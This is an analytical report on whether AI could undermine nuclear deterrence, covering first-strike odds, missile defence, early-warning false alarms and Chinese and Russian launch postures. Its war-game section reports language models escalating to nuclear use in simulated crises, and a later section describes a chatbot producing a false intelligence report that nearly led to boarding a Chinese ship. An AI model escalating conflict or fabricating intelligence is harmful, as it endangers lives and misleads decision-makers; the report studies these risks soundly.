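An attacker that could find every submarine would still have to destroy the silos and mobile launchers in the same few minutes, before the other side could order a reply. Govind Pimpale, who wrote the newsletter scenario about hunting mobile launchers, listed the requirements for such a strike in his June 2026 AI Frontiers essay, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The attacker has to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its silos, launchers and submarines, and intercept any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

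The attacks have to arrive at the same time because an attack on one part of the force would warn the rest. The political scientist Charles Glaser makes this point in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*, by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), a set of reviews of a book by Brendan Green. American missiles and bombers were each vulnerable for part of the Cold War, but the best attack on one would have left time to launch the other.

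### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of preventing a launch on warning, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 submarines, and a 98 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. These are generous figures, given how hard submarines and launchers are to find. If all the outcomes are independent, the chance of complete success is

0.9 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9 × 0.60 × 0.13 ≈ 0.07

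or about 7 per cent. The launchers hurt the attacker's odds most, even though each one is very likely to be destroyed, because there are so many of them. On average, two survive.

The calculation assumes the attacker destroys every silo. If the victim has 300 silos and the attacker fires two warheads at each, every warhead having a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, each silo has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed. But the chance of destroying all 300 is only 5 per cent. Including the silos would cut the odds of complete success from 7 per cent to roughly 0.3 per cent.

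A surprise attack in peacetime is much more likely to succeed, and Pimpale considers it the most feasible kind. Again leaving the silos aside, if only three submarines are at sea and the attacker is sure of hitting the other seven in port and all the launchers in their garrisons, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95³, or 77 per cent. A country can therefore cut an attacker's chances from 77 per cent to 7 per cent by sending its submarines and launchers out in time.

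These figures all assume that the outcomes are independent, but several may share a cause. The same software might analyse the data on both submarines and launchers, and one flaw might silence a whole command network. A breakthrough could also raise every probability at once. If it raised the 0.9 and the 0.95 to 0.99, and the 0.98 to 0.999, the chance of complete success would rise from 7 to 81 per cent.

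Shared causes matter even if the individual figures stay the same. If the successes coincide as much as possible, the attacker's overall chance of success is 90 per cent, the lowest of the individual figures. Shared causes also make failures more extreme. With independent outcomes, one to three launchers usually survive. If a single system tracks all the launchers and either works or doesn't, there is a 98 per cent chance that none survives and a 2 per cent chance that they all do.

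### Why a few survivors are easier to stop

An attacker with missile defences doesn't need a perfect first strike. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for use against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Against 300 missiles launched together, they would stop about 24. But if a first strike left only two missiles, firing four interceptors at each would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one (1 − 0.45⁴) and leave 36 interceptors unused.

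In the main example, this small defence would raise the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation from 7 per cent to about 50 per cent. That assumes each surviving launcher fires one missile with a single warhead and no decoys. It also assumes the interceptors miss for unrelated reasons, though a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool all four.

Even a perfect defence against the surviving launchers would raise the figure only to 54 per cent. In the remaining cases, either the victim launches its missiles on warning or at least one submarine survives. A Russian or Chinese missile submarine carries 12 to 16 missiles, most or all of which could carry several warheads, so one surviving submarine could overwhelm the 44 interceptors.

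Ground-based interceptors try to hit warheads as they coast through space, where a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An interceptor in orbit could hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases warheads or decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far away to reach a given missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed that stopping up to ten intercontinental missiles at once could take about 7,800 armed satellites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Air resistance would bring them down within about five years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them.

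That is 780 satellites for each missile. At the same ratio, stopping 16 missiles from one Russian submarine would take about 12,500. Neither kind of interceptor would help against a nuclear torpedo or a bomb that agents had smuggled into a port.

### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build a defence of this kind, called Golden Dome. In May 2025 President Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The Pentagon now hopes to have a first working version by summer 2028 and the whole system by 2035 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

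General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The CBO's estimate is $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $448 billion without the space-based interceptors, according to Defense One (2026). The two estimates are probably for different systems. The Pentagon refused to brief the CBO, which had to guess how many interceptors the design would include. Guetlein has told Congress that the United States will not produce the space-based interceptors if they prove unaffordable.

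Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for those interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but further funding is less certain. The Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion for fiscal 2027 through a one-off budget measure. In November, Senate appropriators offered $9.4 billion instead and demanded an independent cost estimate. As of December 2026, the United States has no interceptors in orbit and has not decided to mass-produce them.

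Guetlein said in September that the first stage would concentrate on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland", so Washington also fears decapitation. But an attacker would want a defence that could stop a handful of missiles too, to intercept those that survived its first strike. Moscow and Beijing therefore have reason to dislike the system even if it could never stop their full arsenals.

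The CBO thought that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the CBO as saying the strategic consequences were unclear because they "hinge on an adversary's perception of the defense's capability".

### Would AI change the odds?

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably survive AI. On 80,000 Hours, they argued that the attacker has to solve every problem at once, with near certainty, while the defender only has to create doubt. Decoys, faster trucks and netting over roads may create enough doubt, and none of these requires advanced AI. They accept that there could be dangerous periods if AI improves faster than governments can adapt.

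Pimpale's AI Frontiers essay argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a wide gap in AI capability could change this. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the arms race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the price of the rival's missile stayed the same.

But the example depends on a hundredfold cut in cost, and the essay forecasts only a tenfold one. After a tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defence would still need several interceptors for each missile. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious given the essay's own evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so if AI made all of that free, costs would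 fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the cut would have to come from cheaper production and components, which the essay also expects AI to help with.

If costs did fall tenfold, though, they would become manageable. In his longer newsletter piece, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space. At the CBO's prices, they would cost around $9.5 trillion over 20 years. At a tenth of those prices, they would cost just under $50 billion a year, less than 5 per cent of the nearly $1.1 trillion in the Senate's 2027 defence bill, as summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

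A third group expects AI to do research too quickly for a rival's countermeasures to keep up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, says nuclear weapons only "buy time" for a state to find new ways to retaliate. In the past, new weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adjust. If the United States had possessed a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to use it.

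The essay's claims about particular countries are more cautious than its title suggests. It argues that a first strike alone would probably never be certain enough to justify the risk, but that one might work if defences could stop the surviving weapons. It predicts that China will probably stay safe because it has its own AI industry. Russia, which lacks one, might eventually fall so far behind economically that its weapons no longer protect its influence. The smaller nuclear powers would be in the most danger.

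How fast an attacker could deploy all this matters more than how fast it could invent it. Winter-Levy points out that a rival can see interceptors going into orbit or sensors spreading across the ocean, and can respond. Golden Dome will take ten years from announcement to completion if it keeps to its present schedule. Pimpale, who expects preparations to take only two to five years, suggests that an attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as data centres. The disguise would fail once a spy discovered it.

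Better software for analysing intelligence could go unnoticed, but it cannot intercept a missile. Hidden progress is therefore more likely to frighten the other side than to make a complete disarming strike possible.

Testing is a problem for all of the more alarming forecasts. A 90 per cent chance of destroying 100 independent launchers requires a success rate of about 99.9 per cent for each. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, the attacker would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. It could practise on its own launchers and secretly check whether its sensors can follow the enemy's submarines from port. It could not rehearse against the decoys and tactics that the enemy is saving for a war, or test the whole attack even once. This is Winter-Levy and Lalwani's strongest argument. A very capable AI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on guesses about what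 the enemy had kept hidden.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how much failure it could tolerate. In the main example, the chance rises from 7 per cent to 46 if the attacker would accept retaliation from up to three launchers. Winter-Levy said many academics think such figures mean little, because even a few warheads on cities would be a catastrophe. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

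Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, or governments already at war, might accept the loss of a city or two. Pimpale also suggests that very accurate weapons with small warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, weakening the taboo. But that count leaves out retaliation, in which three missiles could kill millions in the attacker's cities. A commenter on the forum essay suggested that an AI able to restore itself from backups might accept the destruction of almost everything on its own side.

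The argument that deterrence will hold is the strongest of the three if the target is Russia or China and the attack comes within the next decade. It is weaker if the target has few missiles and little warning, and it would weaken for every country if AI raised the productivity of factories as much as it has raised that of programmers.

### Is the nuclear balance stable or delicate?

Political scientists were arguing about much the same thing before the AI boom. The theory of the nuclear revolution, associated with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, holds that once two countries can both retaliate, neither gains anything from building more or better weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless kept competing hard through the 1970s.

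In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green explains this by calling the balance delicate, a word he took from Wohlstetter. A small technical change could make the outcome of a war much less certain, so each side had to keep working to protect its second strike and could gain by threatening the other's. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, agrees that American policymakers never took nuclear stalemate for granted. In the same collection, Scott Sagan doubts that policymakers were as firmly in charge as Green suggests. Military planners had defined "city" in a way that meant a president who ordered a strike sparing Soviet cities would have destroyed them anyway.

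Glaser replied that the American deterrent was never really in doubt, because its parts protected one another. He also noted that American leaders rarely calculated how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack, which is odd if they were seriously trying to escape retaliation. But he conceded, "somewhat reluctantly", that Moscow may have had good reason to doubt its future ability to retaliate.

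The Soviet case shows why a first strike has to work against every part of an enemy's nuclear force at once. Soviet submarines were easiest to find while the silos were still hard to destroy. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. But the first MX missiles did not enter service until 1986, and by then the Soviet Union was putting missiles on trucks. Each part of the Soviet force was vulnerable for a time, but these periods did not fully overlap. Rapid progress in AI is worrying partly because it could make such periods overlap.

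### Acting on a small chance

Green's argument holds if one side loses confidence that it could retaliate, even if nobody can actually carry out a disarming strike. Glaser thinks the stronger side gains little from this, because it would still suffer terrible damage in a war. That may well be right, but we can't infer from it what the frightened side will do.

A 7 per cent chance of success should deter any sane attacker, since there is a 93 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. But the defender still has a one-in-14 chance of losing its deterrent if the attack comes, and it has to guess that figure. If it thinks there is one chance in five that its rival has made the breakthrough described earlier, its estimate of the attacker's chance of success rises from 7 per cent to about 22.

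Suppose the government also puts the chance of an attack during the crisis at one in ten. Its overall risk of being disarmed is then about 2 per cent. That is enough to justify sending out the launchers, raising the alert level or letting local commanders fire without a new order. Firing first would still be absurd, because it would bring on the nuclear war the government feared. Winter-Levy warned that the lesser measures make accidents more likely, and the rival may take them for preparations to attack. But a government that waits for better evidence may be caught with its launchers still in their garrisons, where the attacker's chance of success is 77 per cent instead of 7.

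## Does AI in early warning make launch on warning safer or more dangerous?

A government that might lose its missiles within minutes needs to know quickly whether an attack has begun. AI could make early warning more accurate and reduce false alarms. But leaders would also have more reason to believe the false alarms that remained, and a frightened government might launch its missiles in response to one it would once have doubted.

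### From the sensor to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced how a warning moved through the American system. Satellites picked up the heat of a missile's motor, and computers compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Minutes later, ground radars detected the missile itself. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so one natural event was unlikely to fool both kinds of sensor.

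The data went to command posts at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon; and a backup for the Pentagon. If anything looked odd, the duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a second conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third, the missile attack conference, would bring in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

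The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms went up to the second level. Computer failures caused two of them, and an old rocket body falling out of orbit caused another. The fourth came from a Soviet training exercise near the Kuril Islands, in which one of four missiles at first seemed as if it might be heading for Alaska.

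For about half a century, computers have picked out possible missiles and people have decided what the detections mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes much the same division of work in the American system today. The Pentagon is not rushing to change it. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) said that AI for nuclear operations was "taking a back seat", although work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Pentagon gave higher priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and it had already used AI for the first two in the war with Iran.

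### What failed in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Missile crews under the Great Plains strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to ring Carter when he learned that the warning was false. NORAD needed eight minutes to assess the alarm.

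GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later confirmed that test data had got into the live warning system. The cause is less clear than the usual story of a wrongly loaded tape suggests. Investigators spent four months on the problem and could not reproduce the exact failure. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

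The next alarms came from a single faulty chip. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Harold Brown to Carter.

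NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own staff could not see this because their screens did not show what they were sending. Even so, officers at all the posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had different numbers.

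Three days later engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. That alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

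The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because it came from the sensors themselves. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, decided within about five minutes to report it as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He later said he was far from certain. Confirmation came about 15 minutes later, by which time Soviet radars would have detected any incoming missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

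Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would not begin with only a few missiles, would have been weaker against Pershing II, since a decapitation strike might well begin with a handful. The Soviets also would not have had a quarter of an hour to wait for proof.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized the machines' errors. That seems fair, but those errors were easier to recognize because the faulty chip produced nonsense. The test data of 1979 was harder to recognize as false because it was meant to look like a Soviet attack.

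### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm in every 10,000 checks. That sounds like an alarm worth trusting, but its value depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm and *f* is the false alarm rate, the chance that the alarm is real is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The last column of the table shows the effect of software that cuts false alarms tenfold.

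| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real, with 1 false alarm in 10,000 checks | With 1 false alarm in 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

With one check an hour, the older system would give about one false alarm a year. In a tense peace, the chance of an attack might be one in a million per hour, or just under 1 per cent a year, and an alarm would almost certainly be an error. If the chance rose to one in a hundred, as in the worst hour of a crisis, the same alarm would almost certainly be an attack.

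A second type of sensor helps a great deal, but it can still leave serious doubt when a government already expects an attack. Suppose radar would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and it shows nothing after a satellite alarm. In the tense peace, the chance that the alarm is real drops from 1 per cent to about one in 10,000. In the crisis, it drops only from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Much of that expectation comes from intelligence rather than from sensors. The Soviet VRYAN model, for example, could have made an alarm seem more credible without using any data on missiles in flight. An AI system that forecasts war from troop movements and intercepted messages would have the same effect, and leaders might count the same evidence twice. Software might raise the odds of a real attack tenfold because of the crisis and report a 50 per cent chance. A leader who didn't know this, and raised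 the odds tenfold again for the same reason, would arrive at 91 per cent.

### When firing seems worth it

How sure should a leader be before launching? Let *C* be the cost of launching by mistake, and *B* the benefit of launching before the force is lost, if the attack is real. When the chance of a real attack is *q*, launching has an expected benefit of *qB* and an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*. The two are equal when

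q = C / (C + B)

and launching looks worthwhile only above that threshold. If *C* is 100 and *B* is 1, the leader needs to be 99 per cent sure. If *B* rises to 25, 80 per cent is enough.

*B* is small for a country with submarines safely at sea, because it can still retaliate later. It is large for a country that expects to lose its missiles or its command in the next ten minutes. Fear of a first strike therefore lowers how confident a government must be before it fires. It also tends to make the government think an attack is more likely, which makes an alarm more convincing.

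Better sensors can make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Suppose a frightened government will launch if it is at least 80 per cent sure it is under attack, and before each check it puts the chance of attack at one in 10,000. With the older system, an alarm is only 50 per cent likely to be real, so the government waits and never launches by mistake. With the better system, an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real, so the government launches, and one check in 100,000 leads to an accidental nuclear war. A government that needed to be 99 per cent sure would still wait.

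At higher tension the result is reversed. If the frightened government puts the chance of attack at one in 1,000, it already fires on the older system's alarms, which are 91 per cent likely to be real. The better system then makes mistaken launches ten times rarer. More accurate warning is an improvement if a government would have fired anyway or demands near certainty, but it is dangerous if the government has held back only because it did not trust its equipment.

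The formula leaves out a good deal, including options short of launching, such as sending bombers into the air, which SAC was preparing to do in 1980. The values of *C* and *B* are also open to argument. A mistaken launch against a country that can retaliate would destroy both countries, so *C* might be 10,000 rather than 100, and with *B* at 25 the threshold would be 99.75 per cent. As for *B*, if the attack is real, launching early saves few of the leader's own citizens unless it destroys weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. The threat to launch may have been useful as a deterrent, but if the attack is real, deterrence has already failed.

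### What AI could improve

Agahi describes several uses for AI in early warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect when a sensor was behaving unusually. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

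Past false alarms give some idea of how much AI would help. A system trained on years of satellite data might well have learned to recognize sunlight on high clouds at that time of year, and Petrov would not have had to decide whether the alarm was real. NORAD dealt with the faulty chip of 1980 by simpler means. It added a standard check for transmission errors, changed the format of its test message and gave its staff a screen showing what they were sending. AI might have been least useful in 1979, when the alarm came from a simulated attack. Software trained on simulated attacks, for lack of real ones, would probably have classified it as real.

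AI could also save time. If officers need three minutes to check an alarm and software does it in 30 seconds, leaders gain two and a half minutes, which would have mattered to Soviet leaders facing Pershing II. The extra time makes the world safer if leaders use it to wait for radar confirmation. But if they plan on having it, they may come to see launch on warning as practical after previously giving it up as hopeless.

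### What AI could make worse

No country has ever detected a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no examples on which to train or test the software. Peacetime does provide plenty of evidence about ordinary false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000 checks, engineers need about 30,000 checks in a row without a false alarm, which takes less than three and a half years at one check an hour. But a rate measured in peacetime may be no guide to the rate in a war, when satellites might be failing, hackers might be inside the network and many conventional missiles might be in flight.

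An opponent can also cause confusion on purpose. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts, which coped well with stray data, could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after it. An attacker who could feed false signals into the system might set off repeated alarms until officers stopped believing them. A third country or a terrorist group might instead want leaders to believe a false alarm.

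It is also unclear whether people would overrule the software. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed a problem, the students with the computer responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students did it about two-thirds of the time.

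Knowing a little about AI may make people more likely to rely on it too heavily. In an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more still. Politicians may also underrate the danger of accidents. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia threatens nuclear war over Estonia. The public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely if Russia had automated its launch system, but the MPs did not.

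The duty officers of June 1980 did much better than the students. They saw blank sensor displays next to a screen full of missiles and trusted the blank displays. They were trained, but they also had constant practice, with nearly seven unusual detections a day to discuss. Software that filtered out almost all of those detections would leave its operators with very little experience of disagreeing with a machine, and the rare false alarm that reached them would be one the software had failed to recognize as false.

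Accurate information does not guarantee a sensible decision either. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and save American troops. A strike that would kill 100,000 civilians had 31.6 per cent support, and one that would kill 2 million had 27.6 per cent support from a separate group. Seeing both options together cut support for the larger strike to 5.1 per cent, but raised support for a nuclear strike of either size to 40 per cent, because the smaller one now looked moderate.

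The percentages come from ordinary citizens imagining a war with Iran, so they are little evidence of what a president would do with missiles apparently on the way. But if people can barely feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million, a leader may set *C* far too low, and better sensors will not correct that. Slovic and Lin also imagine software correctly detecting that mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official interpreting the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

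### Language models in war games

Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, give another reason for caution about letting software advise on the response. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulated games. In each game, a single model ran all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from diplomatic messages to a full nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

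Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with newer models and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is worrying for any use of such models in early warning, where there is always a deadline.

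These models were playing characters in a text game with no real consequences, and later models may behave differently. Reading a radar track is also a separate task from deciding how a country should respond, and a system could do the first well but the second badly. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether an attack is under way separate from the people who respond to it. A single AI assistant that assessed the warning and then listed the options would undo that separation, even if a human made the final choice.

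### The Chinese ship

The closest thing to a real test came from ordinary intelligence work. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found it was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

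An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military looking like any other. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

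The incident had nothing to do with missile warning, and there is no sign that anyone considered using nuclear weapons. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argued that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force and the fighting to escalate to a nuclear exchange, and each of those steps was far from certain.

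Still, the error got much further than the one caused by the faulty chip in June 1980. Staff at the command posts could see the raw sensor displays then, and they spotted the contradiction within minutes. Readers of the ship report had only a finished document in a familiar format, with no sign that its central claim had come from a chatbot. They caught the mistake because somebody had time to check the underlying intelligence. A president deciding whether to launch on warning would not have that time. A false report of this kind could also make a false alarm more convincing without ever entering the warning system. If it persuaded leaders that war was close, it could raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The next false alarm from a satellite would then seem 99 per cent likely to be real, instead of 50 per cent.

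## Are nuclear-armed states moving toward launch on warning or automatic retaliation?

China is the only nuclear-armed state clearly moving towards launch on warning. Russia and the United States gained the ability during the Cold War and have kept it. North Korean law provides for automatic retaliation, and Russia still has Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending a launch order after an attack has cut normal communications. There is no public evidence that any state lets a computer launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

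### China

For most of its nuclear history, China could have retaliated only after absorbing an attack. In 2019 it still had only some 290 warheads, and fewer than half of those were on missiles with enough range to hit the mainland United States. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that it now has about 620. Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos in three desert fields for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch without fuelling them first.

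The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) judges that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", another name for launch on warning. China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then confirm the attack. After the alert, Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes before impact if an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, or about eight minutes if a submarine fires from closer in and its missile takes 12.

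In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which is good practice for launching missiles quickly from silos. The US Defense Department thinks more than 100 of China's new silos now hold missiles. The Federation of American Scientists identifies the DF-31BJ, which China showed at a parade in September 2025, as a likely silo-based missile. The "J" probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo.

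This is good evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders would do with it. The department qualifies nearly every judgement with "probably" or "likely". It also refers to missiles in the silos, but those missiles may not have warheads fitted. Launching on warning requires equipment that works the first time, and the same report mentions silo lids that malfunctioned because of corruption in procurement.

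China's silos give it a reason to fire early. Suppose the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos and had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If 100 of the silos held missiles, China could fire all 100 by launching on warning, but on average only one would survive if it waited until after the attack.

Yet the attack would use up 640 of roughly 1,800 deployed American warheads, and about two-thirds of them would hit empty silos. The empty silos give China some protection without anybody having to decide within minutes whether to launch. AI could weaken that protection. If software could identify the 100 loaded silos from traffic and maintenance, the attack would need only 200 warheads.

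China denies that its policy is any different. In a November 2025 white paper, quoted by Zhang, it again said that it would not use nuclear weapons first and kept its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Launching on warning would be consistent with that promise if the attack were real, but launching on a false alarm would break it and start a nuclear war.

Other Chinese texts fit the American account fairly well. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that a 2015 defence white paper called for better early warning and a faster response. The 2020 edition of a Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, says land-based missiles should be on high alert.

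### Is China reacting to AI?

Zhang, who works from Chinese-language sources, thinks China is expanding its nuclear force mainly out of concern about whether its missiles would survive an American counterforce attack and then get through American missile defences. China came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and it set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. That was years before the current AI boom, so AI is unlikely to have caused the original decision. It could still affect how many missiles China builds and how quickly it plans to fire them.

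The Defense Department's account of Chinese nuclear forces does not name AI as a cause either. The report discusses AI elsewhere, as a tool the Chinese military wants to use to find weak points in American operations.

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent studies in which Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

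A quicker American decision, like faster image analysis, would help mainly against mobile launchers. The studies are also research papers, not policy, and their authors may have reasons to stress a threat that their own institutes study. But they come from inside the Chinese military, so they are better evidence of its fears than an American analyst's guess. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) argues that "widening perception gaps" increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States.

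Chinese engineers also see AI as a way to make launch on warning safer. The American military requires two kinds of sensor, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, to confirm an attack before it retaliates. China now has both kinds, but Richter and Tom doubt that it follows the same rule. Much Chinese research is on software that would combine the data from all sensors into a single assessment of whether an attack is under way.

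Combining data from several sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one of them. But a very strong signal from a faulty satellite could still produce a confident warning of attack even if radar had detected nothing, and an officer who saw only the warning might not notice the discrepancy. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, the head of an office at a research academy of China's Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed the command system.

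China keeps its launch rules secret, so Richter and Tom infer all of this from journals, and they admit that they cannot be confident. They think automatic retaliation is unlikely. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against it.

### Russia

Russia is open about its reliance on early launch. In October 2018 Vladimir Putin said that Russia's nuclear concept was a "retaliatory-meeting strike", which means launching while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. The doctrine he approved in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory. It also added a condition that allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have been launched and have crossed its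 border.

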